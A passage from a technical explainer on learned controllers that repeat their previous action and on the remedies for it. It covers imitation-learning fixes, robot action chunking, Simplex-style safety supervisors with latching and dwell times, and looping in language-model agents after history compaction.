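In 2020, Wen and colleagues proposed a method that needs only the recordings. Their policy has an encoder, which summarises the recent observations, and a decoder, which chooses an action from the summary. A third network, the adversary, is trained to recover the previous action from the summary. Training rewards the encoder for making this difficult.

In the red-light example, the previous action and the correct current one agree at 99 steps out of 100, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove most of the information about the correct one. The researchers therefore also gave the adversary the correct current action. Removing information that the two actions share then no longer makes the adversary less accurate, so the encoder learns to remove only the extra information about the previous action. A further penalty on the amount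 of information in the summary discourages other irrelevant detail.

They tested the method on six simulated robots that received joint positions but not velocities. The scores below are average rewards over five training runs, and higher is better:

| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the adversary | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |
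| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |

Observation history helped in five of the six tasks even without the adversary, so a policy can benefit from extra observations and still copy its previous action too often.

Training with the adversary made the robot hop much better than ordinary cloning did, but its prediction error on unseen Hopper recordings was about ten times as large. An engineer who chose between the two methods by prediction error would therefore pick the worse controller. The method's designers acknowledged that it gave no significant improvement with camera images.

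### Giving extra weight to moments of change

A 2021 method by Wen and colleagues makes a controller score badly in training when it just repeats its previous action. The method first trains a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone. Where this network predicts poorly, the expert has probably reacted to something new, so the main training gives those moments extra weight.

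In the red-light example, suppose an error at step 61 counts w times as much as an error at any other step. The copycat's total error becomes w, while the policy that responds to the light still has a total of 3, so the responsive policy scores better once w exceeds 3. But if w is 200, even a policy that gets only step 61 right scores better than the copycat, because its 99 errors total 99.

The researchers ran into this danger when they used very steep weights, which sometimes produced a policy that couldn't even stay in its lane. Mislabelled actions could also be a problem, because the copycat network can't predict them either and the method would give them extra weight. Computing the weights took less than 15 minutes on the largest dataset, and the finished policy runs no slower than before.

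They tested it on the hardest CARLA benchmark, a town with dense traffic, with these success rates:

| Policy | With speed as an input | Without speed |
|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Past images too | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Past images, with extra weight on changes | 43.4% | 36.8% |

When speed is an input, the method only brings a policy that uses past images back to the level of one that doesn't. The improvement is more useful when speed is missing, because the policy then has to infer motion from the images. Removing the past images does not fully solve the problem even when speed is available, since Codevilla's cars got stuck with only one image and the speed as input.

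### Predicting the change in action

Chuang and colleagues split the policy into two streams. A memory stream learns to predict from past images how much the expert's action will change. A policy stream chooses the action using the current image and a summary from the memory stream. During training, errors in the chosen action do not update the memory stream, so it can't learn to pass on the previous action as a shortcut.

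At the red light, the change is zero at every step except step 61. A memory stream that always predicted zero would also be 99 per cent accurate. But this prediction doesn't indicate whether the car was braking or accelerating, so the policy stream has to base its action on the light.

They tested the design in CARLA without speed as an input, on 25 routes in four kinds of weather. The table gives average results over three training runs in dense traffic, along with the results of the test with copied images where they reported one:

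| Method | Successful episodes out of 100 | Wrongly stops when the history is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 13.1 | |
| Past images too | 34.1 | 40.9% |
| Adversary | 31.2 | |
| Extra weight on changes | 41.9 | 23.0% |
| DAgger | 42.7 | |
| Predicting the change | 52.0 | 16.2% |

The method needs a second network and full retraining, and neither stream is enough alone. Driving with only the memory stream failed in every episode because its summary had lost too much about the current scene. Letting errors in the chosen action adjust the memory stream reduced successes from 52.0 to 45.0. The complete system still failed in almost half the episodes and stopped wrongly in about one case in six.

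In DAgger, an older method, the learner drives and an expert says what it should have done. If a copycat car sits at a green light for 40 steps, the expert answers "throttle" 40 times, and each answer contradicts the car's previous action. Adding these examples to the training data therefore makes copying the previous action a much less accurate way to predict the expert's answer. But DAgger needs an expert who can answer many questions, 150,000 in this comparison.

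Chuan Wen worked on all three methods (the adversary, the weighting method and the two-stream design), and all the tests were in simulation. The steady improvement is encouraging, but an independent comparison on real vehicles would be stronger evidence.

### Action chunking

Many recent robot policies commit to a block of future actions at once, which engineers call action chunking. It is standard in vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Chunking resembles sending several planned commands in each message in case later messages get lost.

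The best argument for chunking is that it keeps a robot's movements consistent. People often demonstrate a task in more than one good way. If some move a robot arm over an obstacle and others move it underneath, a policy that chooses afresh at every step can switch between the two and produce jerky movements. A chunk keeps the robot on one path for a while. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, describe chunking as the de facto standard for imitating human demonstrations with robots. Chunking has also produced many of the best results in delicate manipulation.

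The price is that the robot can't react to anything new while it carries out a chunk. Their VLA predicts 50 actions at intervals of 20 milliseconds, or one second of movement. The usual procedure executes the first 25, then pauses to take a new image and calculate the next chunk:

25 × 0.02 s = 0.5 s of movement

The model takes 76 milliseconds to produce a chunk, and the network connection adds 10 to 20, so the pause lasts about 0.09 seconds. If something happens just after the robot takes an image, the robot takes its next image 0.59 seconds later and can't respond until 0.68 seconds after the event. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover almost a metre in those 0.68 seconds.

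An action chunk ends by itself, like a time-delay relay, so it isn't a latch. But a stop command has to act downstream of the queue of planned actions. It should also clear the queue, or the robot might carry out the remaining actions when someone releases the stop.

#### Planning the next chunk while the robot moves

Real-time chunking, a method from Black and colleagues, calculates the next chunk of actions while the robot executes the current one. The robot will have carried out some of the old actions by the time the new chunk is ready, so the method treats those as fixed and generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture.

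The new chunk also follows later parts of the old plan, but less and less closely. In an example with 16 actions, the first four are fixed and have a weight of 1. By the published formula, the weight drops to about 0.71 for the fifth action, 0.01 for the eleventh, and 0 for the last five. The method deliberately uses earlier actions as an input, which the copycat remedies try to prevent, but a designer sets how strongly those actions count and when their influence ends.

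Running the calculation in the background removes the pauses, but it doesn't by itself make the robot much more responsive. That depends mainly on how many actions it executes between images:

| Method | Actions between images | Longest wait for a new image | Longest wait for a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 25 | 0.59 s | 0.68 s |
| Real-time chunking | 25 | 0.50 s | 0.62 s |
| Real-time chunking | 6 | 0.12 s | 0.24 s |

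These reaction times are calculated from the published delays, not measured. The last row assumes that the robot starts calculating a new chunk as soon as the previous one is ready. Real-time chunking makes such frequent updates practical because successive chunks fit together.

In 12 simulated tasks involving movements such as throwing, catching and balancing, real-time chunking succeeded more often when it updated more frequently. Temporal ensembling, which averages overlapping chunks, did poorly even with no delay. The average of a path over an obstacle and a path under it may run straight into the obstacle. Bidirectional decoding, which generates many candidate chunks and picks one that fits, did better than averaging but worse than real-time chunking, and it needed much more computing.

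Black and colleagues also ran 480 episodes with a two-armed robot on six tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. They measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken, and added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds to imitate larger models or distant servers. Real-time chunking was as fast with the added delays as without them, while the usual procedure slowed steadily as the delay grew. With either added delay, both averaging methods shook the arms so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop, an interlock outside the learned policy.

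The method's calculation takes 97 milliseconds instead of 76. It also can't change the actions it has fixed, which last about 0.12 seconds at the normal delay and 0.32 at the largest. None of the six tasks gave the robot a sudden reason to stop, so higher throughput is only indirect evidence that it would stop sooner.

*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also favours computing actions in the background, because a large model can almost never finish within one control step. But *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) distinguishes a continuous supply of actions from reactivity and smoothness. A robot that always has another action ready may still be acting on an old image.

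### Do large robot models still copy?

Many VLAs avoid the most obvious form of the copycat problem by using no history. According to *ActMem-VLA* (2026), they often act only on the current observation and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. They could still have an inertia problem, because the robot's state could reveal its last action, as a car's speed does.

Leaving out memory also limits what the robot can do. *ReCAT* (2026) points out that two similar views can call for different actions depending on what happened earlier, and it uses a compact recurrent memory to address this. Designers who add memory to a VLA therefore have to deal again with the problem of policies that repeat their previous action.

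*BPP* (2026), the closest recent evidence, reports that simply adding past observations often fails because policies rely on accidental features of the histories they trained on. It attributes this to poor coverage, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and recordings include only a tiny fraction of them. This fits the red-light case, where no recording shows what to do after 40 steps at a green light because an expert never waits that long.

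Its remedy uses a vision-language model to pick out a few important events and gives the robot only images of those events. Many different histories then reduce to the same short list. Across four real manipulation tasks, success rates were 70 per cent higher than for the best alternative. This result supports the idea that long histories mislead robot policies, but it doesn't show how often the misleading feature is the previous action.

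Large models can take other shortcuts. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) describes VLAs that predict actions from images and neglect the written instruction. A demonstration contains many different images but only one instruction, so training does little to make the model use the words. A model with this fault might continue its old task after someone changes the instruction, even if it never copies its previous action.

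Giving a controller more history doesn't always make it repeat itself more. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that language-model agents browsing the web tended to repeat themselves less when they received past observations. The argument about the red light may not apply to these agents, because they didn't learn only by predicting an expert's next movement from smooth recordings.

As of October 2026, no published test appears to freeze the history of a large VLA and count how often the model wrongly continues or stops. Such a test would need only recordings and access to the model, and would be a sensible check before adding memory to a robot that works near people.

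## Supervisors that switch a learned controller off and on again

Better training makes a learned controller less likely to repeat a wrong action, but it can't rule this out. Engineers can still use such a controller if a simpler fallback can take over. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks the commands of an untrusted high-performance controller and switches to a verified fallback when those commands would put the machine at risk. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the fallback typically halts the machine or uses classical control methods to keep it safe, and engineers must design a switching rule for each system.

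The general name for this approach is run-time assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex, partly because realistic systems with learned parts cannot yet be completely verified.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It worked without any information about what was wrong with the pilot. Similarly, a monitor can protect against a neural network's mistakes even if no one understands how the network works.

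### When the fallback has to take over

A monitor that waits until the machine is in a dangerous state acts too late. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe. The states from which it could do so form the recoverable region, R. If f(s, a) is the state that follows when the machine takes action a in state s, the basic switching rule is:

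if f(s, a) is outside R, the fallback takes over

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, applied this rule to a small simulated rover whose fallback begins by braking as hard as it can. From speed v, braking at 1.6 m/s² takes v²/(2 × 1.6) metres. The rover's state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least this far away:

0.2 m + v²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.01 m

The 0.2 m is the clearance the rover must keep, and the 0.01 m allows for parts of an obstacle that stick out between two sensor beams. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs another 0.2 m to brake, so the limit is 0.41 m.

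This version needs a model that can predict the next state. A simpler monitor checks only whether the machine is now inside the recoverable region, after shrinking that region by the distance the machine can move in one step. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, did this for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path. They simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. The resulting region extended up to 0.681 m from the path, and they reduced this to 0.631 m because the robot can move 0.05 m in one control period.

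The protection is only as good as this analysis of the fallback. With a deliberately undertrained learned controller, the supervised robot strayed up to 0.936 m on a square track. It stayed within the 1-metre limit but went well beyond 0.681 m, because the simulations had not covered turns as sharp as the track's corners.

### Latched and unlatched fallbacks

A fallback controller that has taken over is latched if it stays in charge until a reset or some other stated condition releases it, and unlatched if it can hand control back at the next step. According to Phan and colleagues, the original Simplex designs latched the fallback, keeping the high-performance controller disabled until a person re-enabled it.

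The simplest unlatched supervisor has no memory. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives its rule, which in words is:

- if the learned controller's command leads to a safe next state, use that command
- otherwise, use the fallback's command

This supervisor can chatter like a thermostat with a single threshold. The fallback moves the machine slightly back inside the safe region, the monitor approves the learned controller again, and the learned controller pushes the machine back to the edge. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021), one of four simulated supervisors chattered this way. Chattering makes motion jerky and wears out actuators.

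Latching makes most sense when a takeover is evidence of a fault, as with a trip that requires a manual reset. *Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila, 2026) describes a latched supervisor for a 6,000 kg robot. If the robot comes too close to the edge of its permitted area, or its position estimate jumps or disappears, the supervisor brakes the robot and then sends it to an inspection site. The robot doesn't resume its task by itself. In two trials with injected position faults, one on asphalt and one on soft soil, the robot returned to the site.

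Even with a latch, a supervisor can trigger too late to stop the robot before the edge. This supervisor starts braking 10 cm before the edge, but stopping from the planner's top speed of 0.25 m/s at the set braking rate of 0.1 m/s² takes 31 cm. To stop in time, the robot must already have slowed to about 0.14 m/s when braking starts. An earlier warning mode reduces its speed, but the published proof covers only the distance the robot can travel between two checks.

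Some fallbacks, however, are safe only for a while. Phan and colleagues also tested a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. No controller can take back an excessive dose, so the fallback turns the pump off. This protects against low blood sugar, but leaving the pump off indefinitely would let blood sugar rise too high. False alarms are another reason to return control to the learned controller automatically. A cautious monitor will sometimes take over when the learned controller was doing nothing dangerous, and with a latch, each of these takeovers ends the task.

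Some designers avoid abrupt switching by mixing the two commands:

command = (1 − σ) × learned command + σ × fallback command

The weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as the machine approaches danger. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes weighting for systems sensitive to sudden changes, such as pacemakers. But Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that conflicting commands can cancel each other out. Averaging overlapping action chunks has the same weakness. Blending is also harder to verify because the machine follows neither controller exactly.

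### Returning control in Neural Simplex

Phan and colleagues kept the switch but gave it a stricter condition for returning than for taking over. Their rule is equivalent to:

Fallback_next = Takeover OR (Fallback AND NOT Return)

This is a set-dominant latch, like the motor circuit in which the start button overrides the stop button when both are pressed. Return must be false in any state where an action could cause a takeover, so the two are never triggered together and it makes no difference which one dominates.

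They proposed two conditions for Return:

- **Look ahead.** The supervisor simulates the learned controller for a set number of steps and returns control only if no takeover would occur in that time.
- **Keep a distance.** The supervisor returns control once the machine is more than a set distance from the nearest state that would cause a takeover. (The printed formula uses the farthest such state, which must be a slip, since almost any position would then qualify.)

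The rover uses a distance:

5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 m

The first term is how far the rover can travel in five 0.1-second steps at top speed. At that speed the fallback takes over at 0.41 m from an obstacle and gives control back at 0.81 m, so the supervisor has a gap between its two switching points, like a thermostat. Phan and colleagues found that the exact settings made little difference. The return condition doesn't affect safety in their design, because the monitor keeps checking every command after the learned controller resumes.

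The learned controller can also improve before it resumes. While the fallback drives, a program records what the learned controller would have done and retrains it, with a large penalty for any action that would have caused a takeover. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and drove for 70,974 steps in total, an average of about 156 steps, or 16 seconds, in each of those 456 runs.

The learned controller then ran alone from 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which it output an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, and increased the number in which it reached the target from 865 to 970. Partway through retraining, after 20,000 updates, runs with unrecoverable actions had fallen to 79, but runs that timed out had risen from 35 to 49. A controller can avoid takeovers by making no progress toward the target, so counting takeovers alone is a poor way to decide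 whether it is ready to resume control.

#### The cost of waiting

The delivery robot's supervisor uses a dwell time instead, a minimum period with the fallback before the learned controller may resume. Jäger and colleagues set it to 12.45 seconds, the longest the fallback took to settle from any state in the reduced region. At the fallback's top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 metres in that time, which is most of one side of the square track. These are the results there with the fully trained controller:

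| Controller | Largest deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Both, with the supervisor | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |

The supervisor kept the learned controller within the 1-metre limit. But the combination was hardly faster than the fallback alone, and it strayed further from the path. On a gently curving track, where the supervisor apparently never had to intervene, the combination was about 9 per cent faster than the fallback. A learned controller that the supervisor often has to switch off may therefore add little to the fallback.

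The same group's 2026 design gives the supervisor several verified fallbacks to choose from, so it can recover faster and leave the learned controller in control over a wider range of states. Choosing a fallback took 0.028 milliseconds on average. On a real robot, the system protected a controller trained by behavioural cloning, the method that can produce copycat policies.

### Hysteresis added on purpose

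A single learned policy can chatter too. Suppose a vehicle has to pass an obstacle, and its policy steers left when the vehicle is left of the centre line and right when it is right of the line. Near the line, a small sensor error reverses the decision. If the errors keep alternating, the steering command keeps switching, the left and right turns cancel, and the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle.

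de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, call the places where this can happen critical points. From nearly identical positions on either side of one, the policy sends the system in opposite directions. Their simplest example is a point that moves around a circle to a target at 0 degrees. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a policy that goes clockwise from the upper half and anticlockwise from the lower half, which makes 180 degrees a critical point. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, a point that started there was still nearby four seconds later.

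Their method adds one bit of memory:

1. Train an ordinary policy on the whole circle.
2. Find its critical point, at 180 degrees.
3. Split the circle there into two halves, one for each direction of travel.
4. Extend each half past the critical point. To choose how far, simulate that half's policy backwards in time for half a second from near the critical point. The regions become 0 to 203 degrees and 157 to 360 degrees, so they overlap by about 47 degrees.
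5. Retrain a separate policy on each region, starting from the original one. One policy only has to learn to go clockwise, and the other only anticlockwise.
6. Store which policy is active, and switch only when the measured position leaves that policy's region.

At 180 degrees either policy is now acceptable, and the stored bit determines which one acts. If the clockwise policy is active, an error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) is too small to make the position appear to be past 203 degrees, so the point keeps moving clockwise and soon leaves the overlap.

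De Priester and colleagues tested five starting angles with both initial values of the bit, and applied the same noise to the ordinary policy and the new controller. From 180 degrees, the ordinary policy stayed stuck while the new controller reached the target. From 162 and 198 degrees, the new controller's direction depended on the initial bit, as expected with hysteresis. In a second test, an ordinary policy crashed a simulated vehicle into an obstacle, while the new controller steered around it.

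Their stated rule is that the overlap must be wider than the noise magnitude. If errors can go either way, the safe width is twice the magnitude, because one reading can be too high and the next too low. The overlap on the circle is 47 degrees, well above the required width of about 11. In the obstacle test, the noise was 0.1, and the published paths show only that the overlap was at least 0.11 wide. If it was no wider than that, a run of badly timed errors could still cause chattering.

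The retraining requires no more resources than the original training, but the designer has to know where the critical points are. That is easy on a circle and much harder for a policy that works from camera images.

### A supervisor with a timer

de Priester and Sanfelice (2025), in *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, dealt with systems whose critical points are hard to locate. Their supervisor chooses among several policies, each with a value function that estimates how much future reward the policy would earn from the current state. The obvious rule is to use whichever policy has the highest value. In their example of a point on a line with targets at −1 and 1, errors that alternated between +0.3 and −0.3 made this rule chatter near 0, and the point never reached either target.

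The timer-based supervisor commits to a policy for a while:

1. At each switch, it selects the policy with the highest value and sets a timer to zero.
2. It simulates that policy up to a maximum dwell time, which was 0.5 seconds in the example.
3. It looks for the first moment when some other policy is predicted to be better by a set margin, here 10 per cent. That moment becomes the dwell time. If there isn't one, the maximum applies.
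4. It allows the next switch only after the dwell time has passed, and only if another policy then has the highest value.

They proved that this supervisor brings the system to one of its targets, keeps a minimum time between switches, and tolerates some measurement noise, though the theorem guarantees only that the tolerated amount is above zero. The theorem assumes that each policy can reach its own target from anywhere, that the policies and the system change smoothly enough, and that each value function peaks at its target and falls steadily with distance.

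In a simulated test with four targets on a plane and noise of 0.1, choosing the highest value caused chattering and sometimes failed to reach any target. From at least one starting point, it chattered even without noise. A supervisor with a fixed dwell time did better, but the system could still get trapped between regions, presumably because one dwell period carried it across a boundary and the next brought it back. With the timer-based supervisor, the system reached a target from every starting point tested.

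The reward in that test has peaks and dips across the plane, so the value functions may not fall steadily with distance. In that case, the theorem doesn't cover the test, and the result is only experimental evidence. The method also needs a reasonably accurate model of the system to make its predictions.

### Small corrections near a goal

Heydari Shahna and colleagues measured the effect of two simpler devices in the heavy robot's motion planner. The first, which they call hysteresis, blocks any change in turning rate when the robot points almost exactly at its goal and is barely turning. It depends only on the present heading and turning rate, so it would usually be called a dead band rather than hysteresis. The second, the zero-lock, stops all turning when the robot is within 30 cm of the goal and pointing almost straight at it.

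They removed these devices in simulation, once by retraining the planner without them and once by switching them off in a planner that had trained with both. The table shows how often the robot reversed its turn per run, and an index of how much it wavered near the goal:

| Devices in use | Reversals, retrained | Reversals, same planner | Wavering, retrained | Wavering, same planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
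| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Hysteresis only | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Zero-lock only | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Neither | 1.45 | 1.30 | 0.064 | 0.061 |

Removing both devices roughly doubled reversals and wavering, although together they changed the planner's action at only 2.5 per cent of steps. The robot still reached its goal in 95 per cent of runs, down from 97 per cent with both devices, so they mainly made the motion smoother. It isn't clear which device matters more, because removing hysteresis did more harm in the retrained planner, while removing the zero-lock did more harm in the unchanged one. The number of reversals also varied between training runs by about as much as the differences in the table.

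### How long to commit

Suppose a robot stands midway between two doors 10 metres apart and drives at 1 m/s towards whichever seems nearer. Its position reading can be wrong by up to 0.3 m in either direction. The robot chooses the right-hand door and cannot reconsider until its dwell time ends. Someone locks that door immediately after the robot commits to it. The robot drives away from the midpoint for the whole dwell time, then needs just as long to get back.

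| Dwell time | Distance from midpoint at next decision | Can a sensor error reverse the choice? | Time lost if the door locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.1 m | Yes | 0.2 s |
| 0.5 s | 0.5 m | No | 1 s |
| 2 s | 2 m | No | 4 s |

A dwell time above 0.3 seconds makes chattering impossible. Increasing it further makes a wrong choice last longer, and the only benefit is some margin in case the sensor is worse or the robot slower than expected.

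De Priester and Sanfelice recommend a maximum dwell time longer than the noise divided by the system's top speed. A time just above that minimum can be too short, because the system may move much more slowly near a critical point. In their example on a line, the noise is 0.3 and the speed reaches 4 at the edges of the plotted range, which gives a minimum of 0.075 seconds. Near the midpoint the speed is only about 1, and the point needs about 0.36 seconds to move 0.3 away. Their setting of 0.5 seconds is long enough, but a setting just above 0.075 seconds would not have been.

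Predicting the dwell time wouldn't help with the locked door, because the supervisor calculates it at the moment of switching, from a model that doesn't include someone turning a key, and new evidence can't shorten it. A gap in position, as in the circle example, lets the controller switch as soon as the measured position has moved far enough. However, the position may never move that far, whereas a timer always runs out.

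For a safety fallback, the dwell time should apply only when the supervisor returns control to the learned controller, so that preventing chattering never delays a protective stop. The delivery robot's supervisor waits 12.45 seconds before it gives control back, but it takes control away immediately.

### Smooth handover in industrial practice

When control passes from one controller to another, the output can jump. If a learned controller holds a valve 60 per cent open and the idle fallback has calculated 20 per cent, the valve moves sharply at the transfer. Engineers prevent this with output tracking, in which the idle controller continually adjusts itself to match the active one's output. The result is called bumpless transfer.

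Ai-OPs' *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a vendor's documentation page, recommends this arrangement for learned controllers in industrial plants. The fallback in its example is a PID loop, a PI controller with an extra term for how fast the error is changing. An operator or the program can choose between the two through a selector, which should allow learned control only if the model is in a good state and its connection is valid. While the learned controller is active, the PID loop's output tracks the learned controller's output.

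Tracking could also hand over a stuck value, though this is an inference from how tracking works and the vendor's page doesn't discuss it. If the learned controller has frozen with the valve fully open, the PID loop has been copying that output and starts from it when it takes over. It then closes the valve only as fast as its tuning allows, which may be slow if it is tuned for gentle control. The selector's checks may not detect the problem, since a model can have a valid connection and a good status while its output never changes.

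For the switch back to the learned controller, Ai-OPs notes that the controller typically receives the final control output as an input, so that it can continue from where the fallback left off. A copycat policy relies on the same input. The danger of copying past outputs is probably smaller for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, because training penalises it for the results of repeating a bad action.

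A reasonable precaution is to choose the fallback's starting output according to the reason for the handover. For a planned change of mode, the fallback can start from the learned controller's last output. After a fault, it should start from a preset safe value or from its own calculation, even if that makes the valve jump.

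## Language-model agents that keep acting after the reason has gone

A fallback that tracks a frozen output picks up the fault through its input. Language-model agents run a similar risk at every step, because much of their input text is a record of their own earlier actions.

### The agent cycle

A program called a harness connects the model to its tools and runs this cycle:

1. The harness gives the model the task and the history so far.
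2. The model writes some reasoning and a tool call, such as a command to search a folder or send an email.
3. The harness carries out the call and adds the call and its result to the history.
4. The cycle repeats with the longer history until the model gives a final answer or something outside ends the run.

Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, write the history at step t as

H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, ..., a_(t−1), o_t)

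where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The model chooses its next action, a_t, from the task and H_t. Nothing else carries over from one step to the next, so the agent's memory is a text that other people can read and edit. A researcher can copy the history, delete one line, and see whether the next action changes.

The history eventually outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. Many harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary, usually written by the same model.

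An agent can fail to stop even when it isn't trying to stay on. This section covers these ordinary failures. Deliberate resistance to shutdown is a separate subject.

### Repetition that feeds itself

Language models repeated themselves even before they could use tools. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) credits Xu and colleagues (2022) with finding that models that generate text one piece at a time can enter self-reinforcing loops that are hard to escape. Each repeat adds another copy to the text the model is continuing, which makes a further repeat more likely. The output sustains itself, like the door that triggers its own motion sensor. According to Shapira and colleagues, newer models have often overcome this problem, but it has reappeared in other forms in models that reason at length before answering.

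In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents notice that they are stuck. They ran agents on existing programming, web-browsing and office-software tasks and looked for moments when the history already contained repeated actions that the agent should have abandoned. They froze the whole input at each of these moments and asked various models for only the next action. This put every model in the same situation, which might never recur if an agent ran freely.

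Another model, o4-mini, judged the answers. These are the shares it scored as clear failures when the history was repetitive:

| Model | Clear failures |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% |

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better. The judge agreed with human labels on only about 76 per cent of a sample from the whole benchmark, which makes small gaps between models unreliable. The researchers also picked moments when an agent was already in trouble, so the rates don't show how often agents get stuck in ordinary use. An agent might also fail at such a moment because the task is hard, whatever its history contains, so measuring the effect of the history requires changing only the history.

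### Counting loops

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, made that comparison. They define a looping action as a tool call that matches an earlier call in the same run and returns exactly the same observation. If x_t stands for the call and observation at step t, then

step t is a looping action if x_t = x_i for some earlier step i

The comparison ignores spacing and the order of a call's arguments, but the observations have to be identical.

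In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and found one at row 3, column 0. It later ran the same search twice more and got the same result, because the search could not return anything else until the agent marked that server as visited. The agent did this only later in the run.

A run counts as looping if it contains a single looping action, so a looping run is not necessarily stuck. The definition would also count an agent that checks a slow download twice and reads "not finished" both times, even though checking again is correct. This matters little in the main benchmark, CodeGym, because its tasks are built from static coding problems.

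Most of their experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 300 CodeGym tasks. When the history grew past a set length, the harness kept the instructions and the six most recent messages and had the model summarise the rest. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write:

| History | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|
| Complete | 29.0% |
| Summarised above 8,192 tokens | 51.0% |
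| Summarised above 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| Summarised above 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |
| Cut off at 4,096 tokens, no summary | 65.3% |

Larger Qwen models also looped more often after summarisation. Qwen3-14B looped in 42.9 per cent of runs with summaries and 33.3 per cent with the complete history, while Qwen3-32B looped in 38.5 and 26.0 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B looped about equally often with summaries (43.7 per cent) and the complete history (44.0 per cent), so summarisation isn't always what makes an agent repeat itself.

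For Google's Gemini models, Chen and colleagues first compared the runs in which compaction had occurred with all the runs that kept a complete history. On that comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped 2.9 times as often with compaction. But compaction occurs only in longer runs, which loop more anyway. Comparing the same tasks with and without it gives smaller differences:

| Model | Tasks compared | Complete history | Summarised |
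|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 191 | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 226 | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 139 | 33.1% | 61.9% |

Each percentage comes from one run of the benchmark. The researchers set Gemini's compaction threshold at only 1,400 tokens, roughly a thousand words, so that these short tasks would trigger compaction. The results show that losing history can make a strong model repeat itself, but not how often this happens when an agent compacts a much longer history.

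### With and without the record

To isolate the effect of the record, Chen and colleagues took 300 decision points after compaction. At each point, they made one copy of the history with the agent's most recent call and its result and one copy without them, then sampled the next action eight times from each copy. Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 3.3 per cent of samples with the record and 48.8 per cent without it.

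Removing the record gives the model roughly the input it had before it made the call, so it often makes the call again.

A second test used 150 points at which the agent had actually looped. This time the researchers varied what the history contained:

| History | Next action is the same call |
|---|---|
| Before the agent first made the call | 73.7% |
| The same, plus a note that the agent had proposed the call | 73.9% |
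| The same, plus a note with the proposal and its result | 29.0% |
| Ending immediately after the call and its result | 4.9% |
| Complete, with later steps after the call | 16.5% |
| Complete, but with the record of the call deleted | 53.3% |

A note that the agent had proposed the call did not reduce repeats, but a note that included the result prevented most of them. The actual record worked even better, though its effect weakened as more steps followed it. In a related test, the record's exact wording made little difference. The agent repeated the call in 15.3 per cent of samples with the original record, 17.6 per cent with a one-line version and 43.3 per cent with no record.

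With the record present, the agent still repeated calls when it was sensible to check again. At 80 other points, where an earlier call had returned something different, it repeated the call in 51.7 per cent of samples, about three times as often as at the looping points.

It may seem odd that an agent that repeats a recorded call only 3.3 per cent of the time still loops in 29 per cent of runs with its complete history. But those runs last about 12 steps, and small chances add up:

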